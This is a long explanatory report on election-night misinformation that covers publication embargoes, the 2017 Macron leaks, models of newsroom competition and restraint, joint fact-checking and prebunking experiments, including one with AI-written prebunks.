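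The 2004 exit-poll leak should not have surprised the networks, since CJR's *Blogs Gone Wild* (2004) had described the same thing happening in the February primaries. In later elections, a few representatives of the member organisations studied the data in a sealed room in New York, without phones or internet connections, until 5 p.m. Eastern on election day, according to Time's *A Brief History of Exit Polling*. Poynter's *Exit poll data will be examined in 'quarantine room'* describes them going in at 11 a.m. The room would have prevented the 2004 leak at least until 5 p.m., but it can't prevent leaks after that, when the figures reach newsrooms while most of the country is still voting.

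The five o'clock rule still applied in 2026. ABC News' *What you need to know about the Election Day Voter Poll* (2026) announced a strict embargo on data from the early waves until 5 p.m. Eastern. Voters' characteristics and opinions would follow at about 5:45, and the full tables for each state after its polls closed. The new survey's data is harder to confine to one room, because the survey also reaches voters online and by phone and starts recontacting them the evening before. But a leak would be less useful, since ABC makes most of its projections from counted votes.

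### Bans on publishing before the polls close

No American law requires the networks to wait. Courts treat exit polling as protected speech, and in 1988 a federal appeals court struck down a Washington State ban on conducting it within 300 feet of a polling place. Other democracies have made early publication an offence.

| Country | The rule | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| United States | Networks agree to hold exit-poll results until a state's polls close | None in law |
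| United Kingdom | Nobody may publish statements or forecasts based on what voters say after voting, until the polls close | A fine or up to six months in prison |
| France | Nobody may publish results until the last polling place in mainland France closes | A €75,000 fine |
| Canada | Until 2014, nobody could transmit results to districts that were still voting | Fines, now abolished |

The British ban is in the Representation of the People Act 1983 and covers publication in any form, so a post on social media could break it. British broadcasters must also stop discussing election issues when voting starts. The exit poll at 10 p.m. is therefore the first substantial election news of the day.

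France also bans publishing or commenting on opinion polls on the day of the vote or the day before, and putting out campaign messages online or on air from midnight on Friday before a Sunday vote. The fine for breaking the campaign ban is only €3,750, according to Union des maires du Val d'Oise's *La campagne électorale officielle* (2026), a guide for local mayors. Arcom, the broadcasting regulator, monitored radio and television over both weekends of the March 2026 municipal elections and found no breach, according to its *Rapport sur la campagne en vue des élections municipales* (2026).

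That clean record covers broadcasters, who could lose their licences. In 2012 French Twitter users shared early estimates in code under the hashtag #RadioLondres, named after the BBC's wartime broadcasts to occupied France. Belgian and Swiss news sites have published such estimates openly, because French law does not apply to them.

Canada gave up its ban for much the same reason. The country votes across six time zones, and since 1938 Parliament had prohibited publishing early results so that western voters would not learn the eastern results before voting. In 2000 Paul Bryan, a software developer in British Columbia, posted results from Atlantic Canada on a website before western polls closed. A court fined Bryan $1,000, and the Supreme Court upheld the ban by five votes to four in 2007. By the 2011 election any Canadian with a Twitter account could do what Bryan had done, and Parliament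 repealed the ban in 2014. Staggered voting hours, adopted in the 1990s, still shorten the gap between poll closings without requiring anyone to withhold results.

### The Macron leaks

The best test of a campaign silence is the French presidential election of 2017, when the centrist Emmanuel Macron faced the far-right Marine Le Pen in the second round on Sunday 7 May. *The "Macron Leaks" Operation* (Jeangène Vilmer, 2019) is the fullest account. Jeangène Vilmer directed a research institute at the French defence ministry, which may explain some of the report's warmth towards the French authorities.

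Hackers had been sending phishing emails to Macron's staff since December 2016, and they got into the accounts of at least five close colleagues. The campaign expected this and planted false accounts and phony documents to waste the hackers' time. The files the hackers released mixed real emails with the campaign's decoys and the hackers' own forgeries.

A smaller attack came first. On the evening of Wednesday 3 May, two hours before the last televised debate, someone posted forged papers that seemed to show Macron had a company in the Caribbean and a secret bank account. Le Pen hinted at such an account on air. Journalists and researchers had time to show that the papers were fake before campaigning ended. The second release, on Friday evening, gave them almost none:

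| Friday 5 May 2017, French time | What happened |
|---|---|
| 7:59 p.m. | Links to the stolen files appear on Pastebin, a text-sharing site |
| 8:49 p.m. | Jack Posobiec, an American pro-Trump activist, first uses the hashtag #MacronLeaks |
| 9:31 p.m. | WikiLeaks shares the files |
| 10:00 p.m. | Macron's team alerts the broadcasting regulator |
| 11:30 p.m. | The regulator asks broadcasters not to pass on election information from social media |
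| 11:56 p.m. | The campaign confirms the hack and warns that the files include fakes |
| Midnight | The campaign silence begins, and lasts until 8 p.m. on Sunday |

The files came to 15 gigabytes and included 21,075 emails. On Saturday the election commission, a temporary body that supervised the campaign, asked the media not to report what was in them and reminded editors that spreading false information could be a crime. It also urged citizens not to relay the data, PBS reported. The commission called its statement a recommendation, but the reminder about criminal law added pressure to comply.

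Most of the French press held back. Le Monde told readers that it had seen the documents but would not publish them before the vote, because there were too many to check in time and their release was plainly meant to disrupt the election. It promised to publish any revelations once it had investigated them. An editor at Libération also said the paper would verify the documents before writing about them, according to the Taipei Times. According to *France Fights to Keep Emmanuel Macron Hack From Influencing Election* (2017), a Reuters report carried by Fortune, Libération covered the hack itself prominently, while the television news channels did not mention it. Libération's choice seems better, because readers who have already seen the hashtag need to know that the hack is real and that nobody has checked the files. An outlet can report both facts without repeating the files' contents.

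Macron won with 66.1% of the vote. Reporters who later went through the emails learned how the campaign had raised nearly €13 million so quickly, but found nothing illegal.

### Whether the silence helped

Jeangène Vilmer calls the timing "a double-edged sword". It stopped Macron from answering and left the mainstream press little chance to examine the files, but it also left little time to spread them. Other causes could explain the result just as well. The emails were dull, and the forged ones were absurd. The first accounts to push the hashtag wrote in English. Macron was leading by 20 to 25 points, and Jeangène Vilmer concedes that a weaker French response would probably only have cut his margin.

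The silence also had a drawback. DW's *Officials warn media not to quote #MacronLeaks* pointed out that weekend that the campaign had not specified which files were fake, and that nobody outside it could check the claim. One of Macron's colleagues later admitted passing off real emails as forgeries, including one in which a manager proposed laying off as many staff as possible after 5 May. This was a liar's dividend, and the press had agreed not to examine the files until doing so could no longer affect the vote.

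Slovakia in 2023 is the usual counterexample. There is little evidence that the faked recording of Michal Šimečka changed the result, but he had to deny it during a campaign silence and was clearly worse off than Macron. The race was much closer, and voters could understand a conversation in their own language without explanation. Hardly anyone will read 21,075 emails, so a leak of that kind gets little attention unless journalists find and report the interesting ones. A short clip can reach voters without journalists' help, and then the silence mainly holds back the reply.

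Unlike Šimečka, Macron's team also had four hours to respond before the election silence began. If the hackers had waited until after midnight, the campaign's statement would have fallen within the silence. It might still have been legal, since the ban covers election propaganda, but one of the movement's lawyers later said that overreacting risked breaking electoral law. A sensible silence rule would explicitly let the target of a new accusation deny it.

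French law bars candidates from raising a new controversy so late that their opponents cannot answer it, with a penalty of a €15,000 fine and a year in prison. In 2021 France's highest administrative court annulled a municipal election in Romans after someone posted a video on the eve of the vote that showed a candidate defacing rivals' posters. Annulment is slow, however, and the ban does not cover foreign hackers. A 2018 law lets a judge order platforms to stop the spread of false claims before national elections, but the judge has 48 hours to rule, so a ruling on a leak at 8 p.m. on Friday could arrive as the last polls close on Sunday.

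A fixed deadline also lets people time a release so that opponents have little chance to respond. At 9 p.m. on Friday 20 March 2026, three hours before the campaign silence began, the channel CNews showed a flattering documentary about Rachida Dati, a candidate for mayor of Paris. Arcom had no power to stop it in advance, but warned that a judge might count such a broadcast among the reasons for annulling a close result. The United States has no campaign silence, so candidates there can answer a fake at any hour, but other people can also keep spreading it.

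### When to publish and when to hold

A holding rule is a judgement about risk, and a little arithmetic makes it explicit. Let p be the probability that a claim is true, V the value to the public of publishing it now rather than later, and L the harm of publishing it if it is false. Publishing now gains V with probability p and costs L with probability 1 − p. It is therefore worth publishing when

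pV > (1 − p)L

which rearranges to

p > L / (L + V)

If a false report does 20 times as much harm as an hour's delay, the threshold is 20/21, or about 95%. All the values in the table are illustrative.

| Claim | V | L | Publish if p is above |
|---|---|---|---|
| A candidate has conceded, and checking would take an hour | 1 | 20 | 95% |
| The same, but checking would take five minutes | 1/12 | 20 | 99.6% |
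| The same hour's delay, but the newsroom adds 4 for being first | 5 | 20 | 80% |
| There is a gunman at a polling place | 10 | 20 | 67% |
| The same, counting the voters a false alarm would keep away | 10 | 40 | 80% |

A reported concession can nearly always wait. The votes are already cast or will be soon, and hearing the news at 11 p.m. instead of 10 harms nobody. If a phone call would settle the matter in five minutes, there is almost no reason to publish before making it. The third row shows the effect of competition. Being first is worth something to a newsroom but very little to its readers, and counting it can lower the threshold for publishing by 15 points even when nobody means to be careless.

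A report of a gunman is different because delaying it can also get people killed. The threshold for publishing falls to 67%, so an editor who is only fairly sure should publish. But a false report of a shooting is also an easy way to keep people from voting, and counting that harm raises the threshold back to 80%. It may be best to publish a smaller claim, such as "Police are at the school, and the county has moved voting to the library." An editor can confirm that with one call, and it tells voters what they need to do. The editor can wait for the police before reporting whether anybody fired a shot.

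Rough estimates of V and L are enough, which matters because nobody can measure either one. If L is anywhere from 10 to 40 times V, the threshold stays between 91% and 98%, so an editor who isn't close to certain should hold. The bigger weakness is the estimate of p. The model behind the mistaken call of Florida for Al Gore in 2000 put the chance of error below one in a thousand. Experience can mislead an editor too. On a night when 5% of incoming clips are fake, a newsroom that checked nothing would still be right about 95% of the time, and might conclude that its judgement was good. If it did the same on a night when half the clips were fake, it would be wrong about half the time.

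Editors enforce a holding rule on their own staff, but it usually fails when no editor has approved the words, such as when a guest repeats the held claim in a live interview or a reporter posts it from a personal account. Some outlets also report that "social media users are saying" it, which spreads the claim as well as a headline would.

### Accounts that have signed nothing

An embargo works on people who can be penalised for breaking it. An organisation that breaks the exit-poll embargo can lose its access to the data, and a French channel can lose its licence. The person behind an anonymous account has signed no contract, holds no licence and may be in another country. Nicolas Vanderbiest, a Belgian researcher cited by Jeangène Vilmer, found that 76% of the 1,654 accounts most involved in spreading the Macron leaks were not French. While the French press kept quiet, Twitter became the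 main place where people could discuss the documents, according to a study published by the LSE, and the hashtag #MacronLeaks appeared in nearly half a million tweets in 24 hours.

Restraint by the large outlets still matters because they reach people who never look at such accounts. Most of those tweets probably never reached ordinary French voters, who would have heard about the emails if the evening news had read them out. Agreed publication times also give the public a simple test, though it catches only forgers who get the timing wrong. Any post claiming to show Voter Poll results before 5 p.m. Eastern on 3 November 2026 was either fake or a breach, and any network projection dated before a state's polls closed was almost certainly fake, like the Fox call for Stacey Abrams that appeared at breakfast time.

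The embargo leaves the networks in an awkward position if someone posts an invented "leaked exit poll" at 6 p.m. They hold the real figures but have promised not to release them. They could say the post is false, but if they denied fakes, their silence about a genuine leak would confirm it. The safer course is to refuse to comment on any alleged leak and to tell people in advance when the real figures will appear, as ABC did the day before the vote.

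## Agreements to hold back and to work together

A restraint norm is a shared expectation that outlets will not repeat, or will not hurry to repeat, unverified claims. Unlike with the exit-poll embargo, there is no penalty for breaking it. An outlet that ignores it gains an audience within minutes, and any damage to its reputation comes later.

### Two outlets and one unconfirmed concession

Suppose two outlets receive the same statement at 10 p.m., in which a Senate candidate concedes. Both think it is 80% likely to be genuine. Each can publish at once, or check for an hour and publish only if the statement is genuine. The numbers in this game are illustrative.

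The audience for the story is worth 10 points. An outlet that publishes an hour before its rival gets 8 points and its rival gets 2, while outlets that publish together get 5 each. An outlet that publishes a fake loses 10 points for the damage to its reputation. The statement has a one-in-five chance of being fake, so an outlet that publishes now loses an average of 2 points in reputation. An outlet that checks first avoids this loss but has a story only 80% of the time.

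| Your choice | If the rival publishes now | If the rival checks first |
|---|---|---|
| Publish now | 5 − 2 = 3 | 8 − 2 = 6 |
| Check first | 80% of 2 = 1.6 | 80% of 5 = 4 |

Each outlet earns more points by publishing now, whatever its rival does, so both publish and get 3 points each. If both had checked first, they would have got 4 each. Economists call this a prisoner's dilemma. The public also loses, because one time in five it hears of a concession that never happened.

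**Reputation** changes the result if errors cost enough. Let p be the chance that the statement is genuine, c the cost of publishing a fake, F the audience for going first and T the audience for a tie. An outlet facing a patient rival does better by checking when

c > (F − pT) / (1 − p)

Here that is (8 − 4) / 0.2, or 20 points, twice the cost assumed above. Above 20, checking is also the better choice against a rival that publishes at once. If both outlets think the forgery is 95% likely to be real, the required cost rises to 65 points, so fear of embarrassment gives the least protection against the most convincing fakes.

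A shared check helps mainly if it is faster. If a joint team could settle the matter in five minutes, going first might be worth only 5.5 points and going second 4.5. Checking would then score 4 against a patient rival and 3.6 against a hasty one, while publishing now would score 3.5 and 3. Splitting the staff cost of an hour-long check would save money but leave the reward for going first unchanged.

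**Repeated competition** also encourages outlets to wait. If each outlet will wait only if the other has always waited, waiting is the better choice when the next such decision matters at least two-thirds as much as this one. Networks that compete in hundreds of races can meet that condition. Someone with an anonymous account can abandon it tomorrow, so they have no such reason to wait.

Suppose a third outlet publishes the statement without checking and takes half the audience. The first two then compete for the remaining 5 points, which they would split 3.5 to 1.5 if one published first. At 80% confidence both should still check, because there is less audience left to win. But if they treat the third outlet's report as evidence and raise their confidence to 90%, publishing immediately becomes the better choice again. If the third outlet was relying on the same forged statement, the first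 two have no basis for their extra confidence.

Shahanaghi (2022), in *Competition and Errors in Breaking News*, models a fuller version of the game, in which any number of newsrooms wait for confirmation and choose when to publish. An outlet's reward depends on its place in the order of publication and on how strongly the audience believes it had confirmation. Even an outlet with no rivals will publish without confirmation if errors do it little harm, because the audience can't see what it knew. An outlet with rivals also fears being second and is tempted to copy them. Shahanaghi cites the 2000 presidential election as a case of clustered errors, although the networks were all relying on the same faulty data.

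*The newsroom dilemma* (Pant and Trombetta, 2025) reaches a more hopeful result. In its model, readers see which outlet published first but not how long each spent on research. A good outlet can then show its quality by coming second, so competition can lead to more research. This happens only when the prize for being first is small, which is hardly true of a concession on election night. The model also implies that a political operative with an urgent rumour might do best to give it to several outlets at once, so that each fears being scooped. A newsroom that learns its competitors received the same anonymous document should probably become more suspicious of it.

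The outlet that breaks an agreement is likely to be the one with the least credibility to lose. *How Media Competition Fuels the Spread of Misinformation* (Amini, Bayiz and colleagues, 2024) modelled outlets that trade credibility for immediate attention, and found that highly partisan sources were more likely than centrist ones to spread falsehoods. All three papers rely on mathematical models, which can show what pressures outlets face but not how strong those pressures are in a real newsroom.

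### Rules that need no agreement

An outlet can avoid part of this problem on its own. The Associated Press says that other organisations' race calls "have no bearing" on when it declares a winner. In the three-outlet game, an outlet following this rule would not raise p from 80% to 90% just because another outlet had published. The rule doesn't depend on anyone else's promise, so no rival can break it. The AP probably loses less by following it than a television channel would, because the AP sells its service by subscription and doesn't lose a customer each time a viewer changes channel.

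An outlet that stays silent about a candidate's victory speech loses its audience to other sources. The AP's rule is to report the speech and say that it has not declared a winner. This works for a speech that a reporter can confirm, but an outlet would still need to check a written statement from an unknown sender before reporting it.

In the early hours after Election Day in 2020, networks broadcast live a speech in which Donald Trump claimed to have won states he had not won. Before the 2024 election, *To fight misinfo, news outlets are putting plans in place* (Bauder, 2024) reported that networks would have to choose between cutting away from such a speech and having fact-checks ready immediately. Adding the facts is harder in a live broadcast than in a written report.

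### Ignore, watch, answer or rebut

A newsroom that knows a claim is false still has to decide whether to mention it, because repeating a fake to deny it may introduce it to people who would not otherwise have seen it.

| Response | What the newsroom does | When it fits |
|---|---|---|
| Ignore | Publishes nothing | The claim is confined to a fringe site or a few accounts |
| Watch | Logs the claim, calls the officials and drafts a check | The claim is moving to new platforms or groups |
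| Answer without repeating | Publishes the true information alone | People are asking about the subject, but few have seen the fake |
| Rebut prominently | Names the claim and calls it false in the headline | Much of the public has seen it, or it could stop people voting |

Several people have published rules for when to stop ignoring a claim and rebut it. Tim Richardson, who runs PEN America's programme on journalism and misinformation, tells reporters to leave a claim alone if they see it only on a fringe platform and to debunk it once a large section of the public has noticed. In *The Oxygen of Amplification* (2018), the media scholar Whitney Phillips similarly bases the decision on whether a story has spread beyond the online community where it started. Claire Wardle of First Draft, a non-profit that trained journalists in verification, called this moment the tipping point and warned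 that reporting either too early or too late can do harm.

None of these rules gives a number, but a little algebra shows what the number would depend on. Suppose a share q of an outlet's audience has already seen the fake. A rebuttal does each of them an amount of good b, and does each of the others an amount of harm h by introducing the claim. The outlet should rebut when

q > h / (b + h)

If introducing the claim to someone who hasn't seen it does a tenth as much harm as correcting it does good for someone who has, the outlet should rebut once 9% of its audience has seen the fake. If the harm and good are equal, it should wait until half have seen it. The experiments described below suggest that the harm is small when readers see the correction alongside the claim, but they don't measure how much coverage encourages the person who made the fake.

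A false claim that could keep people from voting should be corrected before it is widely known, because a correction after the polls close is useless. On Election Day 2026, Georgia advised voters to check their polling places on the state's own page, which would have been useful even to those who had not received a misleading text.

### Strategic silence and its critics

Joan Donovan and danah boyd, who study online manipulation, used the term "strategic silence" for deliberately denying coverage to people who seek it. They pointed to the early 1960s, when American Jewish organisations urged newspapers not to publicise George Lincoln Rockwell, the leader of the American Nazi Party. Similarly, many newsrooms now avoid naming mass shooters or limit how often they do so.

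The best evidence that joint restraint can work comes from suicide reporting. After Austrian newspapers toned down their coverage of suicides on the Vienna underground in 1987, suicides and attempts there fell by roughly three-quarters. The papers could have this effect because people in Vienna mostly learned of such deaths from them. News organizations that stay silent have much less control over the spread of a video on X, but they can still keep a claim from people who don't use such sites, as they did in France in 2017.

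Critics of strategic silence reply that people who hear a rumour will search for it anyway. Michael Golebiewski and boyd used the term "data void" for a search term that returns little reliable material, which manipulators can fill first. Election night often produces such voids because nobody has written about, for example, a shredder in a particular county before the rumour about it starts. Richardson told Bauder of a fear of "bad actors coming in to fill the void" while a close election is undecided. Julie Pace, the AP's executive editor, said all a news organisation can do is fill the space with facts as quickly and accurately as possible.

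Chatbots may make the problem worse, because they answer even when good sources are scarce. Democracy Works' *Democracy's AI-Fueled Information Challenge* reports that chatbots answered 34% of election questions incorrectly when researchers tested them before a May 2026 election in Scotland. Most of those questions had correct answers available somewhere, but if reliable outlets had ignored a new rumour, a chatbot might find only the rumour.

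The two positions are closer than they sound, as boyd's part in both suggests. The case for silence is strongest when speaking would repeat the fake, and weakest when nobody has published anything on the subject. A county page that explains how staff store and count mail ballots fills the void without spreading the rumour. Someone has to write it beforehand, or at least be free to write it on election night.

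### Newsrooms that checked together

First Draft ran the best-known experiment in joint checking, CrossCheck, during the 2017 French presidential campaign. Thirty-seven newsrooms and other partners, mostly French, worked together for about ten weeks and published 67 checks. At least two partners had to approve each check, which then carried the logos of the newsrooms that supported it. Partners gave up the chance to be first with a check and received a share of the credit for all of them.

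Nikos Smyrnaios and colleagues at the University of Toulouse interviewed journalists and readers for an evaluation that First Draft published. Journalists said they had learned new verification skills and thought harder about which rumours deserved attention. Some readers found a check more impartial because rival newsrooms had signed it. But First Draft had organised the project, and interviews can't show whether fewer people believed false claims.

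A separate experiment during the same campaign measured beliefs, though it did not test CrossCheck's work. Oscar Barrera and colleagues showed 2,480 French people misleading claims by Marine Le Pen about immigration and gave some of them the correct figures. The corrections improved what people knew but did not reduce support for Le Pen. For an election desk, better knowledge is most of what it needs, because it wants people to know who won and whether officials counted the ballots.

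American newsrooms mostly made separate plans in 2024. The New York Times assigned reporters to search the internet for conspiracy theories on election night. NBC News made 30 reporters "county captains" in places where it expected a tight race, and PBS worked with PolitiFact. According to *Peeking behind the curtain* (Bauder, 2024), the AP had a dozen journalists explain its calls in plain language. Pace said this was a direct response to the anger over Arizona in 2020, and that a record of 99% accuracy was not an explanation. The presidential race was called before dawn, so the plans were tested for only one night.

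Joint work had increased by 2026. In August, Lead Stories, PolitiFact, FactCheck.org, AFP's fact-checking service and the Spanish-language Factchequeado began a weekly newsletter of their midterm checks. In *Fact Checking Midterms*, Duke (2026), the editor of Lead Stories, called it the first joint campaign of its kind among American fact-checkers and wrote that such alliances had long been common in France, Brazil and Nigeria but rare in the more competitive American market. The newsletter could help other newsrooms recognise a recurring story, but a weekly publication is too slow to answer a rumour that starts at 10 p.m. on election night.

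PolitiFact also recruited local outlets in nine states. These partners could reach about 15 million television households, according to Sanders (2026) in *PolitiFact announces national partner network to cover critical midterm races*. The choice of states turned out well, since the partners were covering the races in Ohio, Maine and Texas whose candidates were the subject of fakes in October. PolitiFact planned to have its whole staff work on midterm claims on Election Day, according to Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026).

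Just before the vote, Newsroom America reported that Lead Stories had joined the AP and five other newsrooms to track election misinformation. Sharing the work could save such a group many checks. In a hypothetical case where seven newsrooms each checked the same ten fakes, they would do 70 checks. If they divided the fakes and had a second newsroom confirm each one, as CrossCheck did, they would do 20.

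Lead Stories, the AP and NewsGuard each found different facts about the fake Cleveland news clip, and readers would have needed all three to learn everything. But newsrooms that rely on one check will all repeat any mistake in it, as the networks did with their shared supplier in 2000. The second signature is worth getting only if the second newsroom does some checking of its own.

### Prebunks

A prebunk is a warning or explanation given before a false claim reaches its audience. Many prebunks draw on inoculation theory, which compares showing people a weakened false argument and its refutation to giving them a vaccine. Election rumours suit prebunking because they recur. *Anticipating Election Misinformation in the 2026 Midterms* (Brouard and Harper, 2026), published nearly four weeks before the vote, lists the false claims that voters were likely to see.

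Writing a good prebunk takes skill because it must explain a false claim without making it persuasive. In *Towards Generalizable AI-Assisted Misinformation Inoculation*, Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2024) tested whether a language model could write prebunks. They gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet an article that promoted a rumour, along with official facts about election security. They revised their instructions on one rumour until reviewers wanted no further edits, then used the same instructions for four more.

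In August 2024, 4,293 registered voters were each assigned one of five rumours, about voter fraud, voter rolls, hacking, voting machines or the blue shift. Half read the AI-written prebunk for that rumour and half read an article about remote work. Everyone then read a lightly edited article from the conservative site Breitbart promoting the rumour. They rated their belief in the rumour from 0 to 10.

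Average belief rose from 4.89 to 5.32 among people who saw no prebunk and fell from 4.85 to 4.78 among those who saw one. The prebunk therefore lowered belief by about half a point, almost entirely by preventing a rise. The voter-roll article was the most persuasive, raising belief by a full point without a prebunk and by 0.05 with one. The blue-shift article persuaded nobody, so its prebunk had no rise to prevent. Prebunks that people had reviewed worked no better than those the model wrote alone.

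The effect on belief in the rumour was smaller after a week but still measurable. Confidence in the national count fell in both groups after they read the Breitbart article, but by about 0.2 points less among people who had read the prebunk. That difference had disappeared a week later. An announcement from Caltech, where the work began, says the prebunk protected confidence in elections for the whole week, but the paper found lasting effects only on belief in the rumours. The official facts came from CISA's Rumor vs Reality, a federal web page that is no longer available, so anyone using the method now needs another trusted source.

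Linegar, Sinclair and colleagues (2026), in *AI-Authored Prebunking Against Election Rumors*, repeated the test with 5,432 voters in the last days before the 2024 election. Most talked to a chatbot, and about one in nine read an article with the same content. Belief in the rumours fell by 0.32 points immediately and was still 0.20 points lower a week or two later, after the result. The article reduced belief about as much as the chatbot did, although too few people read it to detect a small difference.

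Those effects are small next to the partisan divide. Before the experiment, Republicans averaged about 7.0 on belief in the rumours and Democrats about 2.5, a gap 14 times the size of the immediate effect. Confidence in the election depended mostly on who won. After Trump's victory, Republicans' confidence rose by about a point, several times the effect of any prebunk.

In *Prebunking and credible source corrections increase election credibility*, Carey, Fogarty and colleagues (2025) compared two ways of countering fraud claims before the 2022 midterms. Some participants read a "prebunk", which described security measures and warned that others might mislead them. Others read about Republican judges and officials who had rejected Trump's fraud claims. Joe Biden's 2020 win was accepted as rightful by 71.8% of those who read neither, 75.4% of those who read the prebunk and 76.1% of those who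 read the Republican testimony. Among Republicans, acceptance rose from 32.5% to 38.5% with the prebunk and to 43.8% with the testimony. The prebunk's effect lasted longer, and participants who read it were still less likely to believe in widespread fraud that December.

The team then tested the warning separately. The security information raised confidence and reduced belief in fraud only when the warning was left out, although the difference between the two versions was too small to be certain. Brian Fogarty, a co-author, suggested in Lucy Institute's *‘Prebunking’ false election claims may boost trust in elections* that people warned of deception in a polarised setting "can become more skeptical of the message itself". The warning did help people tell true statements about fraud from false ones. An election office that mainly wants to reassure people should explain its safeguards and probably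 leave out the warning.

### Corrections after the fact

A prebunk can't cover an event that nobody predicted, so most election-night checks will reach people after the fake does. They still help. *Investigating the role of source and source trust in prebunks and debunks* describes experiments in four European Union countries that compared warnings before a misleading article with corrections after it. Both made people 4 to 7 percentage points less likely to agree with the false claim, whether or not they named the European Commission as their source.

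Researchers once feared that corrections would strengthen false beliefs, but later studies have found this to be very rare. Linegar and colleagues looked for this effect in both parties and found none. *Accurate Information Can Substantially and Durably Increase Republicans Beliefs in Election Integrity* (2026) reviews a growing body of work in which people usually move towards the evidence, even on disputed political questions.

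A larger problem is that few people see corrections. Participants in these experiments read the correction because researchers showed it to them, but a voter at home can scroll past it. For example, if a prebunk lowered belief by half a point and one voter in ten read it, the average across all voters would fall by 0.05 points. Outside experts raised the same doubt about the work in the United States and Brazil, and one asked Scientific American whether "just one message in a sea of misinformation" could make up for everything else people see.

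### Explaining a slow count

Delayed results lower trust even when nobody spreads rumours about the delay. In *Voters distrust delayed election results, but a prebunking message inoculates against distrust*, Lockhart, Gaudette and colleagues (2024) asked nearly 10,000 Americans about Arizona's 2022 election for governor. Some learned that news organisations had taken six days to call the race. Some first watched a 40-second video by the state's chief election official explaining why accurate counting takes time. The percentages are the shares of respondents who trusted Arizona's results "some" or "a lot".

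| | Not told of the delay | Told of the delay |
|---|---|---|
| No video | 66.7% | 60.2% |
| Video first | 69.1% | 64.1% |

News of the delay lowered trust by 6.5 points, and the video restored 3.9 of them. According to the abstract, the video "more than makes up" for the delay, but on these figures it recovered about 60% of the loss. The video also raised trust among people who never heard about the delay, so it probably worked more as general reassurance than as protection against the effect of the news. Hearing of the delay lowered trust by 9.6 points among Republicans and 3.6 among Democrats, but the video also raised trust most among Republicans.

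The survey took place months after the election and measured trust only once, so it can't show whether a video seen in October would still help on election night in November. Still, the video is cheap, an election office can make it months ahead, and the delay it explains is nearly certain in some states, a combination few other defences against election-night rumours have.

### The charge of collusion

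Rival newsrooms that agree on what not to publish risk being accused of hiding something. In a related case in 1945, the US Supreme Court ruled that the AP had broken antitrust law with by-laws that let its members keep local competitors out of the association. Justice Hugo Black wrote that the Constitution protects the freedom to publish, but "freedom to combine to keep others from publishing is not" protected. An outlet that follows its own rule, as the AP does with race calls, faces much less legal risk than a group that punishes outsiders.

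In 2023 Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the anti-vaccine group he then led and others filed an antitrust suit against the BBC, the AP, Reuters and the Washington Post over the Trusted News Initiative, a partnership that shares warnings about false stories. They alleged that the partners had worked with social networks to suppress competing publishers. In 2025 the Justice Department filed a brief arguing that antitrust law can protect competition between viewpoints. American newsrooms planning an alliance to share evidence therefore have a reason to leave each member free to decide what to publish.

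A stronger example for the charge of bias comes from October 2020, when the New York Post published emails from a laptop that had belonged to Hunter Biden, the candidate's son. Twitter blocked links to the story for about two days, and many news organisations treated it warily because it resembled the Russian leaks of 2016. Reporters at other newspapers later authenticated thousands of the emails. Caution was reasonable on the first day, since nobody outside the Post had examined the files. But Twitter went beyond caution by stopping other people from sharing the story, and the caution helped one side just before an election.

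Newsrooms can reduce the risk of a repeat by publishing their rule before the election, applying it to claims that help either party, and setting a time to review each held story. A log of held items, released a week later, would let critics count how many had favoured each side. Even with these steps, a joint statement from news organisations that Republicans already distrust may persuade few of them. An AP-NORC poll that Bauder cited found that about a quarter of Republicans had strong trust in the national count in 2024, compared with three-quarters of Democrats.

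In the experiment by Carey and colleagues, Republican officials moved Republican opinion more than a neutral explanation did. This suggests that alliances should choose their messengers with more care. An alliance that includes conservative outlets, or quotes officials from the losing party, should be more persuasive than one that simply adds more members. Mike Lawler was this kind of messenger for Westchester on Election Day 2026, when he denied that the broken scanners were a plot against his campaign.

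## What a coordinated burst does to the whole system

A newsroom that can check one suspicious video well may fail on a night when 40 arrive every hour, because its staff have a fixed number of hours and a forger with a video generator can make more fakes for almost nothing.

### The queue

Suppose a newsroom starts receiving 40 suspicious items an hour at 7 p.m. and has ten checkers, who each need 30 minutes per item. They finish 20 an hour, so the queue grows by 20 an hour and reaches 60 by 10 p.m. If they work in order of arrival, an item that arrives at 10 p.m. will wait until 1 a.m. before anyone opens it.

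If *a* items arrive each hour and the staff can clear *c*, the queue after *t* hours is (*a* − *c*)*t* items, and the newest item will wait (*a* − *c*)*t* / *c* hours. When items arrive at twice the rate the staff can clear them, the newest item will wait as long as the burst has lasted so far.

Delays start before arrivals reach 20 an hour, because items come in clumps and some take much longer to check than others. With ten checkers and random arrivals, a formula that the Danish engineer A. K. Erlang developed for telephone exchanges gives an average wait of about 4 minutes at 15 items an hour, 20 minutes at 18 and 50 minutes at 19, if each rate lasts long enough for the queue to settle. A forger may therefore need to add only three or four items an hour to cause long delays in a busy newsroom.

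Thirty minutes is a reasonable guess for deciding whether to use an item, but publishing a fact-check takes much longer. Lead Stories' midterm checks with known timing took from about three hours to more than a day. *Hoaxy* (Shao and colleagues, 2016), an older study of Twitter, found that people typically shared fact-checks 10 to 20 hours after they shared the false stories. Those delays include time when nobody was working on the item, so they can't simply replace the 30 minutes in the calculation. They suggest, though, that the public would wait longer for an answer than the queue calculation implies.

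### Grouping copies and sorting by consequence

The 40 items may contain only 12 separate claims, because people crop, caption and repost the same material. Ten checkers can handle 12 claims an hour, but someone first has to identify the copies. If that takes two minutes an item, it uses 80 minutes of staff time every hour and leaves enough for about 17 checks.

The real ratio may be better than that. NewsGuard had found 432 appearances of 32 false midterm claims on 12 platforms by 26 October, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). That is 13.5 appearances per claim, about four times the ratio in the example. But NewsGuard was counting claims it already knew to be false, and its total covered more than one evening. New fakes on election night would probably have fewer copies in their first hour.

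Claim-matching software can do much of the sorting. It turns each text into a list of numbers, so that statements with similar meanings get similar numbers, and then compares each new item with every claim in the log. For a video, it first has to transcribe the speech or compute a short code from the frames, one that still matches after the video is compressed. Full Fact is one organisation that builds such tools.

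If the software misses a copy, someone repeats a check. Missing one in five of the 28 copies among the 40 items would add about six checks an hour, bringing the total to 18, slightly more than the staff have time for. Wrongly matching a genuine video with a known fake is much worse, because the newsroom then rejects real evidence without looking at it. A person should therefore confirm every match, so some of the two minutes remains even with good software.

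A forger can also spend a few seconds changing the county's name in a prompt to produce another fake that needs its own check. Forty videos of ballots being shredded in 40 different counties need 40 phone calls, because a denial from one county doesn't cover the next.

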